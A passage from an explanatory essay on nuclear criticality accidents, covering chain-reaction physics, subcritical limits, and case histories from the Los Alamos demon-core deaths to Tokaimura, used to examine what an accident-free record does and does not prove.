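# Criticality Accidents and What Safe Operation Below a Threshold Shows

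## What a criticality accident is

A criticality accident, which specialists also call an excursion, is an unintended nuclear chain reaction in uranium, plutonium or another fissile material that people are handling. It can happen in a tank, a drum or a stack of metal parts. Most of the harm comes from a burst of radiation that can kill a person standing nearby. Without a neutron detector, people cannot tell by sight or touch how close a tank is to a chain reaction.

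Because the hazard begins only past a threshold, a safe record, meaning a history of operation without a criticality accident, is hard to interpret. This mattered in practice in the 1950s, when American plants were taking on more material and a wider range of jobs. In *Safety Experience*, a chapter of the Los Alamos laboratory's 1996 guide to the subject, Norman Pruvost and Hugh Paxton wrote that a long accident-free period before 1958 had made extra safety effort difficult to justify. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because their systems have caused no catastrophe so far but might become dangerous in a new way at some unknown level of ability. In the nuclear case, at least, physicists know exactly what the threshold consists of.

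### Fission chains and the number k

A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 can split it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, be absorbed by a nucleus that does not split, or escape from the material. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. Material is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is 1, and supercritical when k is above 1.

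To see how much turns on small differences in k, start with 1,000 neutrons and multiply by k once for each generation.

| k | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 904 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,105 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

After ten generations, all three populations are within about 11 per cent of the original 1,000. After a thousand, one is extinct and another has grown 21,000-fold. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) modelled excursions in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, the standard catalogue of these events, using neutron lifetimes from a hundred-millionth of a second, as in bare metal, to a ten-thousandth of a second, as in a solution. With those lifetimes, a thousand generations take between ten microseconds and a tenth of a second.

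In subcritical material, a stray neutron still starts a short chain of fissions, but every chain ends. The material also amplifies the neutrons from any steady source by a factor of about 1/(1 − k).

### Why critical mass is not a fixed number

Critical mass is the smallest mass of fissile material that brings k to 1 in a given arrangement, so it changes with the arrangement. Pruvost and Paxton (1996), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide*, list mass as one of eight factors that can affect criticality.

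Water causes most of the trouble in plants. Its hydrogen slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 and plutonium-239 far more readily than fast ones do. Adding water lowers the critical mass from tens of kilograms to a few hundred grams. Adding still more raises it again, because hydrogen also absorbs neutrons, and a dilute enough solution cannot go critical in any quantity. The limits below, from the chapter that follows *Safety Experience*, apply to material surrounded by a thick layer of water. They are safety limits, so they are slightly below the true critical values.

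| Subcritical limit | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass as solid metal | 20.1 kg | 5.0 kg |
| Mass in solution | 0.76 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Volume of solution | 5.5 litres | 7.3 litres |
| Diameter of a cylinder of solution | 13.7 cm | 15.4 cm |
| Thickness of a slab of solution | 4.4 cm | 5.5 cm |

Any one of these limits is enough by itself. A uranium solution in a cylinder no more than 13.7 cm across stays subcritical at any height and concentration, because so many neutrons leak out through the sides. Engineers call this favourable geometry, and they prefer it to rules about quantity because it doesn't depend on operators remembering a limit. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it loses the fewest neutrons. Reconstructing a 1958 accident at Los Alamos, McLaughlin and colleagues estimated that a shallow layer of solution had needed 2.94 kg of plutonium to become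 critical, while a sphere of the same solution would have needed 0.84 kg.

Enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the uranium, also matters. Below about 5 per cent, uranium metal on its own cannot go critical in any amount, but rods of such uranium standing in water can. Many power reactors work this way.

Criticality also depends on a vessel's surroundings. Any material that scatters escaping neutrons back into the vessel is a reflector. A 21-kilogram sphere of uranium-235 metal goes critical when surrounded by 15 cm of water or 3.8 cm of beryllium. A person standing nearby is also a weak reflector. Plants use cadmium because it absorbs neutrons strongly, but Pruvost and Paxton warn that a layer of it around a vessel acts as a reflector if there is no water outside the layer. Neighbouring vessels exchange neutrons, so several that are each subcritical alone may be critical as a group. Flooding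 the room can make a tightly packed group critical, while draining the water may make a more widely spaced group of large units critical.

The same liquid can be safe in one vessel and deadly in another. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, workers poured about 45 litres of uranium solution into a precipitation vessel 45 cm across. The plant's licence called for storage columns of favourable geometry, narrow enough that the same 45 litres would have been far below critical. In the wide vessel the solution went supercritical, and two of the workers died. Years of safe storage in narrow columns are good evidence that the columns are safe, but almost no evidence that a wide tank in the same building would be.

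### Delayed neutrons, prompt critical and the dollar

A reactor can go slightly past k = 1 without disaster, and operators do this every time they raise power. This is possible because a small share of the neutrons arrive late.

Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second of the fission, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook. The rest are delayed neutrons, which come from the decay of fission products with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds. DOE's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* (1993) gives the delayed share of all neutrons as 0.65 per cent for uranium-235 and 0.20 per cent for plutonium-239.

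That small share determines how fast a barely supercritical reaction grows. In uranium-235, the delay averaged over all neutrons, prompt ones included, is about 0.08 seconds, some 800 times the lifetime of a neutron in solution. In a uranium solution at k = 1.001, the power would grow by a factor of 2.7 every tenth of a second if every neutron were prompt. With the delayed neutrons, the same growth takes roughly a minute, which leaves time to notice and act.

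The protection lasts only as long as the chain needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Once k is high enough for the prompt neutrons alone to reach 1, the material is prompt critical and the power rises far faster than a person can react. Physicists call the distance from critical to prompt critical one dollar, and a hundredth of it a cent. With the DOE fractions, a dollar runs from k = 1 to about 1.0065 in uranium-235 and to about 1.0020 in plutonium-239. (The exact figure shifts a little from one assembly to another, mainly because delayed neutrons start out slower than prompt ones and are less likely to escape.)

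The margin is less than a third as wide for plutonium as for uranium-235. If a slip raises k to 1.003, the reactivity in uranium-235 is about 46 cents, and delayed neutrons still govern how fast the power rises. In plutonium, the reactivity is about a dollar and a half. The power in a piece of plutonium metal would multiply by 2.7 roughly every ten microseconds, until heat expanded the metal enough to stop the rise.

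The margin is also small in grams. By Pruvost and Paxton's rule of thumb, a 1 per cent change in k near critical corresponds to about a 3 per cent change in critical mass. A dollar therefore corresponds to about 2 per cent of the critical mass for uranium-235 and 0.6 per cent for plutonium. For solutions near the mass limits in the table above, that is about 15 grams of uranium or 3 grams of plutonium. In a 1956 experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with uranium solution 130 mm deep in a tank 76 cm across, McLaughlin and colleagues put the difference in depth between critical and prompt critical at 1 mm.

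### What happens in an excursion

Witnesses have often described a blue flash. A pulse of neutrons and gamma rays accompanies it and harms the people closest to the vessel before any alarm can help them.

There is usually no explosion, because the reaction upsets the conditions it needs. Heat makes the material expand, and in a solution the fragments of split nuclei also break up water molecules and fill the liquid with tiny gas bubbles. Both effects let more neutrons escape, so k drops and the power falls. McLaughlin and colleagues give a simple model of this in which k falls in proportion to the energy released:

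Δk(t) = Δk₀ − bE(t)

Here Δk₀ is the initial excess, E(t) is the energy released up to time t, and b is a constant for the system. If the material starts Δkₚ above prompt critical, the first power spike releases energy 2Δkₚ/b, so doubling the overshoot doubles the energy, at least for small overshoots. In fast metal systems, the spike leaves the material about as far below prompt critical as it started above.

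In a solution, the reaction often restarts. The bubbles rise and leave, k climbs back above 1, and another pulse follows. French researchers deliberately produced such excursions in two series of experiments, CRAC and SILENE. They typically saw a first spike, then weaker ones every 10 to 20 seconds, then a rough plateau of power. The reaction may go on until enough liquid has boiled off or splashed out, or until somebody intervenes. At Tokaimura it continued for nearly twenty hours.

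In the same experiments, a solution whose reactivity peaked at 90 cents behaved much like one that peaked at $1.10, and the first spike disappeared only when the peak was about 50 cents or less. A criticality accident in a solution begins when k passes 1, and its severity changes gradually with peak reactivity, with no sharp jump at prompt critical.

Criticality accidents release modest amounts of energy, but their radiation can kill people nearby. Past accidents have ranged from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ fissions. A fairly typical accident of 10¹⁷ fissions releases about 3.3 megajoules, enough to warm 45 litres of water by about 18°C. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper by the NCSD Education Committee, part of the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division, puts the dose one foot from such an accident at about 200 gray. One of the men who died at Tokaimura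 had received the equivalent of 6 to 10 gray. The dose falls sharply with distance, and everyone killed in a plant accident was within about a metre of the vessel. In most cases the equipment could be used again after little or no cleaning.

### The Los Alamos review and its two categories

Most of what outsiders know about criticality accidents comes from the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, which the Los Alamos laboratory published in May 2000. American and Russian specialists wrote it together, adding 19 Russian accidents to a catalogue that William Stratton had begun at Los Alamos in the 1960s. They delayed printing in 1999 to include the Tokaimura accident. The review describes 60 accidents and leaves out excursions in large power reactors.

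Of the sixty, 22 happened in process plants, where workers dissolve, purify and convert fissile material. The other 38 happened during critical experiments or in research reactors. In *Domestic and International Consensus Standards for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Bowen still counted 22 known process accidents worldwide in 2025. Twenty-one of the 22 involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. Liquids need less fissile material to go critical, and they leak, flow, change concentration and take the shape of whatever vessel holds them. The plant accidents killed nine people, and the experiments and small reactors killed twelve.

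The review separates the two groups because experimental crews bring material to criticality on purpose, while plant controls are meant to rule out even near-critical arrangements. Experimental crews usually know the physics, and they run the planned approach from behind shielding or by remote control. Plant operators are seldom experts in the physics, and they often work within arm's reach of the vessels.

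That difference also affects how much a crew can learn from a safe record. An experimental crew that has stopped at k = 0.99 normally has neutron counts that show how close it came to criticality. A plant crew may know only that no accident happened, which would be true whether the tank was at k = 0.5 or k = 0.99.

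## Laboratory accidents, where people knew they were near critical

Neutron counters did not always save the people who used them. At Los Alamos, the physicists Harry Daghlian, in 1945, and Louis Slotin, in 1946, each let a piece of reflector fall into place while working by hand with the same ball of plutonium. Both died of the radiation. They understood the theory and knew that one more piece could make the ball critical.

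The ball weighed 6.2 kg and consisted of two nickel-plated hemispheres. After Slotin's death it became known as the demon core. By itself it was subcritical, and the experiments measured how much reflector was needed to make it critical.

### Harry Daghlian, 21 August 1945

Daghlian was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide, a dense reflector, around the core. *What Has Happened to the Survivors* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) gives the fullest account. Two similar experiments had gone well that day. The next, with five bricks on each side, was scheduled for the following morning, but Daghlian began it at 9:55 that night. The only other person there was a guard, sitting three or four metres away and reading a newspaper with his back to the bench. In recollections included in *Critical Assemblies* (2021), the physicist who led the group before Slotin said that working alone broke the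 rules.

Daghlian had four layers of bricks in place and was moving the last brick of the fifth layer over the core when he saw from the counters that it would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled back, the brick slipped from his hand and landed on the centre of the stack. His former group leader recalled that Daghlian had not known how slippery the bricks were. A blue flash lit up the guard's newspaper. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the stack apart by hand, staying close to it for at least ten minutes.

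Each brick weighed 4.4 kg, and McLaughlin and colleagues put the complete reflector at 236 kg. He had therefore placed about fifty bricks without trouble, and the brick that caused the fatal accident made up less than 2 per cent of the reflector's mass.

The accident produced about 10¹⁶ fissions. Hempelmann and colleagues estimate Daghlian's dose at 2 gray from neutrons and 1.1 gray from gamma rays. McLaughlin and colleagues give 510 rem, an older unit that allows for the greater harm neutrons do. The two figures agree if the neutron dose counts double. He received a substantial part of the gamma dose after the flash, while dismantling the stack. *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, 1948) says he might have survived if he had moved away.

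Sources disagree about when Daghlian died. McLaughlin and colleagues say he died 28 days after the accident, and Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) repeat that figure in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*. Hempelmann and colleagues give 24 days, and Atlas Obscura's *The Nuclear ‘Demon Core’ That Killed Two Scientists* gives 25. Linda Hall Library's *Harry Daghlian* (2022) gives the date as 15 September 1945 but counts the interval as 26 days. That date is almost certainly right, and it fits both the 24-day and 25-day figures. The accident happened late in the evening, so a death earlier in the day on 15 September would have come 25 calendar days later but only 24 full days later. Hempelmann was also well placed to know, because he co-wrote a clinical study of both fatal cases in 1952.

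### Louis Slotin, 21 May 1946

Slotin took over the critical assemblies group in late 1945. He knew in detail how Daghlian had died because he had co-written the laboratory's report on the accident. His predecessor recalled Slotin saying, rather shaken, that Enrico Fermi had given him "perhaps an even chance to survive" the work. *May 21, 1946* (2014), a history column in the American Physical Society's APS News, gives a different version, in which Fermi warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept ignoring the safety rules.

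On the afternoon of the accident, Slotin was training his successor and was about to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini. He had no experiment scheduled, but he decided that an impromptu one would be the best lesson, although six people besides the two of them were in the laboratory.

The reflector this time was beryllium, in two hemispherical shells. The core sat in the lower shell, which was 13 inches (33 cm) across. Earlier measurements had shown that closing a 9-inch (23 cm) upper shell over it would make the assembly critical. Slotin first rested the upper shell on aluminium spacers an inch thick. Then he held it with his left hand, his thumb in a hole at the top, and removed the spacers. He rested one edge on the lower shell and propped up the opposite edge with a screwdriver. He was working the screwdriver out when it slipped, and the upper shell dropped onto the lower one.

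Slotin threw the shell to the floor, probably in less than half a second, but about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions had already taken place. He received about 10 gray from neutrons and 1.1 gray from gamma rays, and died nine days later. His body partly shielded his successor, who received about 1.9 gray and recovered after six months of fatigue. Everyone's radiation badge was in a lead box about 30 metres away, so investigators had to work out the neutron doses from radioactive sodium in the victims' blood. Two of the eight people who survived the two accidents later died of leukaemia. Hempelmann and colleagues thought radiation was the likely cause, though the brother of one of them had died of the same disease.

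### How far past critical the core went

McLaughlin and colleagues estimate the excess reactivity at up to about 15 cents in Daghlian's accident and about 10 cents in Slotin's. They do not state whether they measure this from critical or from prompt critical, which is one dollar higher.

The 10 cents must be measured from prompt critical. If the assembly had been only 10 cents above critical, delayed neutrons would still have controlled the reaction, and the power in plutonium would have taken more than a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7. The power would hardly have changed before Slotin got the shell off, and the assembly could not have produced anything like 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions. Measuring from prompt critical also fits the rest of the record, since McLaughlin and colleagues describe Daghlian's assembly as having passed prompt critical, and Hempelmann and colleagues believed that both assemblies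 had.

On 2 October 1945, Los Alamos staff reran Daghlian's accident to measure the dose. They got about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions with a peak of 60 cents above critical, well short of prompt critical. This does not show that the accident itself stayed below prompt critical, because Daghlian pushed the brick off too quickly to produce that many fissions at 60 cents. At that level the power takes several seconds to rise 2.7-fold, and it has to do so many times over to build up from a weak neutron source.

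Counted this way, k peaked at only about 1.002 in both accidents. By Pruvost and Paxton's rule of thumb for converting k into mass, the fallen brick and the fallen shell each took the core as far past critical as roughly 40 grams of extra plutonium would have.

### What the earlier successes had shown

Los Alamos physicists had carried out hundreds of experiments of this kind by hand with negligible exposure, according to Hempelmann and colleagues. Slotin's share of them is unclear. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Death of Louis Slotin* says he had done the same experiment "several times before", and Atlas Obscura refers to "many previous experiments", but neither gives a number.

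Those runs were good evidence about the physics, since they showed which shells would make the core critical and gave the group reason to trust its counters. They were much weaker evidence about how often an experimenter's hand would slip. If one run in 200 ended in a slip, an experimenter would still have a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without one. Runs without a slip also could not test what would happen after one, and in these arrangements only the experimenter's grip kept the assembly subcritical. Slotin had removed the spacers that would have caught a falling shell.

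Hutchinson and colleagues also describe two excursions at Los Alamos earlier in 1945 that nobody there counted as criticality accidents, which made the record look better than it was. In February, the crew of an experiment called Dragon, which they deliberately pushed past prompt critical for an instant at a time, got a final burst of 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, compared with about 10¹¹ in a typical burst. The uranium blocks blistered and swelled. In June, water leaked into a box of uranium blocks standing in a tank, and the assembly went supercritical before the tank was full. It had no emergency shutdown device. Three people received nonfatal doses, and the laboratory was using the uranium again three days later.

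At least one session that ended without an accident had also come close to one. The physicist Robert Wilson recalled watching a member of the critical assemblies group stack cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table, with a single neutron counter as the only safeguard. Wilson noticed that the counter was dead because its voltage supply had burnt out. When the counter came back on, it lit up immediately. He thought a few more cubes would have taken the stack past critical. Wilson complained furiously to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave the next day for the Trinity bomb test and let the matter drop. APS News quotes him as saying that the incident was still on his conscience because he might have saved two lives by pursuing it.

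If Wilson had not looked at the counter and the man had stopped a few cubes early, the session would have counted as another success. Experimenters have better evidence than plant crews only when their instruments are working and someone is reading them.

### The move to remote operation

The scientists in charge had considered remote control but rejected it because, according to Hempelmann and colleagues, no reliable mechanism was available. The physicists feared that a mechanical failure might cause a small nuclear explosion, whereas a meticulous operator could stand beside the assembly and receive very little radiation.

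That reasoning was not foolish, but it left out what gravity would do after a mistake. Los Alamos already had machines, built for the uranium hydride experiments, that used air pressure to raise the lower half of an assembly into the upper half and shut down automatically if the neutron count passed a set level. If something goes wrong on such a lift, the lower half can fall away, whereas if a person drops the last piece of reflector while holding it above the core, it completes the assembly. The operators of these machines still stayed in the room.

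Daghlian had a warning and obeyed it at once, but the brick was already above the core. Slotin knew beforehand that closing the shell would make the assembly critical. Neither man had enough distance or time between the warning and the slip for the warning to help, because a falling brick can take an assembly from subcritical to prompt critical in a fraction of a second.

After Slotin's death, the laboratory ended hands-on critical experiments and set up a remote site. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, the new rules required crews to work remotely unless the assembly could become critical only through several independent and improbable failures at once. Crews also had to monitor the neutrons, bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to respond, and predict the critical point from measurements taken below it. They had to fit two independent shutdown devices and follow written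 procedures.

Excursions continued, but usually with nobody nearby. In the foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, the Los Alamos physicist Hugh Paxton recalled the person at the controls crying "a disaster!" during the first one. The operators were a quarter of a mile away and were unharmed.

| Excursion | How the crew worked | Fissions | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 (Daghlian) | By hand | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 510 rem, fatal |
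| Los Alamos, 1946 (Slotin) | By hand | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2,100 rem, fatal |
| Los Alamos, 1952 | Remotely | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| Oak Ridge, 1956 | Remotely | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 rem |
| Los Alamos, 1957 | Remotely | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Insignificant |
| Livermore, 1963 | Remotely | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.12 rem |

The Livermore excursion was more than a hundred times the size of Slotin's. About 15 kg of uranium burned and another 10 kg melted onto the floor.

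The crews in these later cases were just as prone to error. In 1952 two people independently made mistakes in the same calculation, and nobody drew the graph that the rules required, which would have shown that the planned stack of uranium plates was too big. At Livermore the crew raised the core into its reflector seven times and took a normal reading each time. The eighth assembly also looked normal until the metal suddenly went supercritical. Investigators believed that the slightly off-centre core had lifted some of the surrounding rings out of place the first seven times, and that the rings settled properly around it on the eighth. If so, the earlier readings came from a looser arrangement than the one the crew thought it was measuring.

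### Oak Ridge, 1 February 1956

The Oak Ridge crew was deliberately working even closer to critical. They were measuring how fast the power rose in a barely supercritical uranium solution, in the wide, shallow tank where 1 mm of depth separated critical from prompt critical. The tank held 58.9 litres, about 100 millilitres short of critical. Spread over the whole tank, the missing 100 millilitres would form a layer about a fifth of a millimetre deep.

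Air pressure pushed the solution into the tank through a valve that the operator controlled remotely. The operator added a little more solution, and the instruments showed the power growing at an apparently steady rate, by a factor of 2.7 about every 30 seconds. The operator then turned the switch to "drain", but the power began to grow faster. Later tests showed that pressure left in the supply vessel could keep pushing solution into the tank for several seconds after the switch moved.

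The crew and the automatic system triggered the emergency shutdown at almost the same time, and a sheet of cadmium dropped into the tank to absorb neutrons. The excursion followed immediately. McLaughlin and colleagues think the sheet, which was slightly bent at the bottom, started waves that met and briefly heaped up the liquid. In a tank this shallow, a narrower and slightly deeper pool is much more reactive. The solution reached about two dollars above prompt critical, and some of it splashed out.

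At Oak Ridge the instruments worked and the crew responded correctly, but the shutdown device probably set off the burst. The margin was only 1 mm, so even the disturbance from the safety equipment mattered. Nobody was beside the tank, so there were no serious injuries.

### Hand assembly in the Soviet Union and Russia

Remote operation protects people only during the steps done remotely. Two Soviet specialists died in 1968 after an accident at Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory in the Urals, during a step their equipment could not do remotely. They had completed one assembly during the day and stayed into the evening to repeat it with one change, a polyethylene ball in the hollow centre of the uranium core. The senior man expected the ball to make little difference. He also left the lower half of the reflector much closer to the core than the procedure allowed, and the counters that would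 have alerted them had been off since the daytime run.

As the two men lowered the upper reflector on a hoist, one guiding it with his hands, the assembly went past prompt critical. The younger man died three days later and the older one after 54 days. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste; both men had theatre tickets for that evening. The laboratory had a rule that specialists should assume every unmeasured system to be critical, and the two men's successful daytime experiment had used an assembly with an empty centre.

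A similar accident happened at Sarov, Russia's main nuclear weapons centre, on 17 June 1997. *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2001) describes the normal procedure. A technician stacked metal shells by hand, with a supervisor present and a loudspeaker clicking in time with the neutron count. Everyone then left, and motors brought the two halves of the assembly together while the crew watched from behind several metres of concrete. Staff relied on calculations and earlier experiments to keep the hand-built part subcritical.

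The experimenter was an expert, working alone and without the proper paperwork. He was rebuilding an assembly that had worked well in 1972, using dimensions from the old logbook, but he copied the outside diameter of the copper reflector as 265 mm instead of 205 mm. The largest shells he could find reached 258 mm, so he used those to build the lower half, which surrounded about 44 kg of uranium. The 1972 experiment was sound evidence about a thinner reflector, but the extra copper brought the lower half close to critical before he had started on the upper one.

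He dropped the first upper copper shell while putting it in place. The assembly jumped to about 6.5 cents above prompt critical. He saw a flash, left the room, shut the door and reported the accident. He had received about 45 gray from neutrons and 3.5 gray from gamma rays, and he died 66 hours later.

The automatic shutdown worked as designed and dropped the table, which would normally have separated the two halves. But everything needed for a chain reaction, including the fallen shell, was already in the lower half and dropped with it. The uranium settled at an estimated 865°C and kept reacting for six and a half days, until a recovery team used a remotely controlled vacuum gripper to lift most of the assembly out of its outer copper shell.

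## Plant accidents after a change of procedure

Plant crews usually work without neutron counts, so a change in how they handle the material can bring it close to critical without their knowing. The best-documented example is the accident at Tokaimura, Japan, on 30 September 1999. A crew poured six batches of uranium solution into a tank without trouble, and the tank went critical while they were pouring the seventh.

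The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. It worked mostly with uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, for power reactors. A small separate building, which JCO used for about two months a year, handled enrichments of up to 20 per cent, mainly for the experimental reactor Joyo. Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* quotes a specialist who had visited the building as saying that JCO ran it "like a back-street workshop". The order in September 1999 was for 16.8 kg of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent, dissolved in nitric acid.

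### The licensed process and the shortcuts

Under JCO's licence, workers dissolved uranium oxide powder in a purpose-built vessel and pumped the solution into storage columns of favourable geometry. Nitrogen bubbled through the columns to mix the solution, which workers then drained into bottles. At this enrichment, the limit was 2.4 kg of uranium per batch. The building also had a precipitation tank, 450 mm wide and 610 mm high, for customers who wanted solid oxide. The licence allowed only one batch in this tank at a time.

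JCO had to deliver the solution in lots larger than the batch limit. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the official Japanese inquiry, each lot had to be uniform, with a volume of about 40 litres and 14.5 kg of uranium. This meant mixing six batches together, and the committee listed this mixing step among the causes of the accident.

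JCO changed the process in stages without asking the regulator. *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in the French atomic energy commission's magazine Clefs CEA, says that workers began dissolving purified uranium in stainless steel buckets in 1993 and extended the practice to impure uranium in 1996. Using buckets saved about an hour. The solution then still went into the narrow columns.

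Other accounts differ on the dates. The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) mentions only a change in November 1996. *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000) gives the findings of three American specialists, who put the first use of buckets in 1986. But they also found that JCO first processed uranium of about this enrichment in 1993, so the French date seems more likely.

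Sources also disagree about who inside JCO approved the use of buckets. The French article says the safety group did. The American nuclear regulator, NRC (2000), says the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the revised procedure without the safety management division. The American visitors heard that nobody could find a record of a safety committee review, which supports the NRC's version.

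Using buckets was less reckless than it sounds, because one batch in a bucket could not go critical. A batch contained 0.45 kg of uranium-235, well under the 0.76 kg that is safe in solution whatever the shape of the vessel. The company's written procedure also let workers collect six or seven batches, about 15 kg of uranium, in the columns. That broke the licensed mass limit, but the columns were narrow enough to keep the uranium from going critical.

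For the 1999 order, the crew used the precipitation tank instead of the columns. The drain under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product containers, and the tank had a mechanical stirrer. According to Clefs CEA, the supervisor asked the production engineer about the change beforehand, and the engineer saw no need to consult the safety managers. Under JCO's rules, that consultation was optional.

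| Procedure | Most uranium in one vessel | What kept it subcritical |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets | 2.4 kg | Small mass |
| Narrow columns | About 15 kg | Shape |
| Precipitation tank, as licensed | 2.4 kg | Small mass |
| Precipitation tank, as used in 1999 | 16.6 kg | Neither |

### Seven batches

Three men worked on the order. For each batch, they dissolved the powder in a bucket and transferred the solution to a five-litre flask. One man then poured from the stairs beside the tank while another stood on the floor and held a funnel. They finished four batches on 29 September and continued with the rest the next morning.

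| Batches poured | Uranium in the tank | Multiple of the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 kg | 1 | None |
| 2 | 4.8 kg | 2 | None |
| 3 | 7.2 kg | 3 | None |
| 4 (end of first day) | 9.6 kg | 4 | None |
| 5 | 12.0 kg | 5 | None |
| 6 | 14.4 kg | 6 | None |
| Most of 7 | 16.6 kg | 6.9 | Critical at about 10:35 |

Investigators found 183 grams of uranium still in the flask, which accounts for the difference between 16.6 kg and seven full batches. The IAEA and the American visitors put the volume in the tank at about 40 litres. McLaughlin and colleagues give 45 litres, which better fits the intended concentration of 370 grams per litre.

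The tank was close to critical by the end of the sixth batch. Specialists at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute (JAERI) gave the American visitors estimates of 0.1 litres per second for the pouring and 10 cents per second for the rise in reactivity, so each litre added about a dollar of reactivity. The seventh batch added roughly six litres, which means the tank had probably been about six dollars below critical before it, at k ≈ 0.96. The sixth pour was no different from the first for the men at the funnel. Once the tank was critical, about ten more seconds of pouring made it prompt critical.

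The water in the tank's cooling jacket also contributed by reflecting neutrons. Clefs CEA says the same 16.6 kg would have stayed subcritical if the jacket had been empty.

### What years of safe work had shown

Between March 1993 and June 1998, JCO produced 963 kg of uranium for Joyo in this building. If the crews kept to 2.4 kg a batch, this took at least 400 batches. The batches made in buckets were good evidence that one batch in a bucket was safe, but they would have gone just as smoothly whether the precipitation tank went critical at 5 kg or at 50 kg.

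The tank probably had a safe record too, since several of those campaigns made oxide and the licensed process used the tank for that, one batch at a time. An experienced worker could have said truthfully that neither the buckets nor the tank had caused trouble. If earlier crews had used the full allowance in the columns, the worker could have added that 15 kg in one place had been harmless, although nobody had put that much in the tank.

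The six pours before the accident at least went into the vessel where it happened. They showed that the vessel's critical mass was above 14.4 kg, but not how far above.

The crew had hardly any experience of the process. The NRC reports that two of the three men had never operated it and the third had done so for only a few months. JCO had not made fuel solution for Joyo for about three years. According to Clefs CEA, the crew relied instead on their long experience with uranium enriched to 5 per cent, for which the mass limit was 16 kg. This is plausible, because the whole order was 16.8 kg, only slightly over that limit. But the tank contained 3.1 kg of uranium-235, while 16 kg of 5 per cent uranium contains only 0.8 kg.

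### An accident the licence had ruled out

JCO had submitted an analysis concluding that a criticality accident was not credible in this building, and the regulator, Japan's Science and Technology Agency, had accepted it. The NRC quotes the safety review as finding "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". The review may well have been right about malfunctions, since no equipment failure contributed to the accident. The American visitors thought the review's conclusion must have depended heavily on workers following the procedures.

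The agency last fully inspected JCO in 1992. It started monthly patrols in 1998, and inspectors went through the building twice, both times when no one was working there. The NRC also reports that in 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby, the agency decided that it did not need to inspect JCO because JCO had had no reportable events. The agency was treating a safe record as a reason not to check whether the plant still operated in the way that had produced that record.

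JCO had no criticality alarm because its licence ruled out a criticality accident. Its gamma alarms went off, but it had no neutron monitors and no plan for a continuing chain reaction. The ambulance crew arrived eleven minutes after the accident without dosimeters and reportedly did not know what kind of accident it was. JCO did not notify the government until 11:19. Neutron readings at the site boundary first indicated at about 17:00 that the reaction was still going on.

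By then the mayor of Tokaimura had acted without waiting for advice from the national or prefectural government. At 15:00 he began evacuating the 161 people living within 350 metres. At 22:30 the prefecture advised about 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors.

JCO employees had to drain the cooling jacket to stop the reaction. From 02:35 on 1 October, small teams went to the pipes outside the building for two or three minutes at a time. Opening the drain valve released only a little water, and breaking the pipe still left some in the jacket, so they blew out the rest with argon gas. The reaction stopped at about 06:15, nearly twenty hours after it had begun. Workers then added boric acid, a neutron absorber, which had to come from another site because JCO had none.

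McLaughlin and colleagues give the doses in gray equivalent, a unit that, like the rem, counts neutrons more heavily. The man holding the funnel received 16 to 20 gray equivalent and died 82 days later. The man pouring received 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. The third, who was at a desk a few metres away, received between 1 and 4.5 and left hospital after almost three months.

The IAEA initially estimated doses of up to about 120 millisieverts for the workers who drained the jacket, but JAERI later put the highest dose at 48 millisieverts. World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* puts the highest estimated dose to a member of the public at 24 millisieverts, about half the annual limit for radiation workers.

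The government revoked JCO's licence in early 2000, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. Compensation totalled an estimated 13 billion yen, of which the nuclear insurance pool covered only 1 billion. Japan also revised its nuclear law to require periodic inspections at fuel processing plants.

### Wood River Junction, 24 July 1964

A plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, had a fatal accident eight days after a change of procedure. The plant had opened that March to recover highly enriched uranium from scrap, and it used trichloroethane as a solvent to clean the uranium solution. The designers had expected each charge of solvent to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. Staff had to wash small amounts of uranium out of the used solvent before throwing it away.

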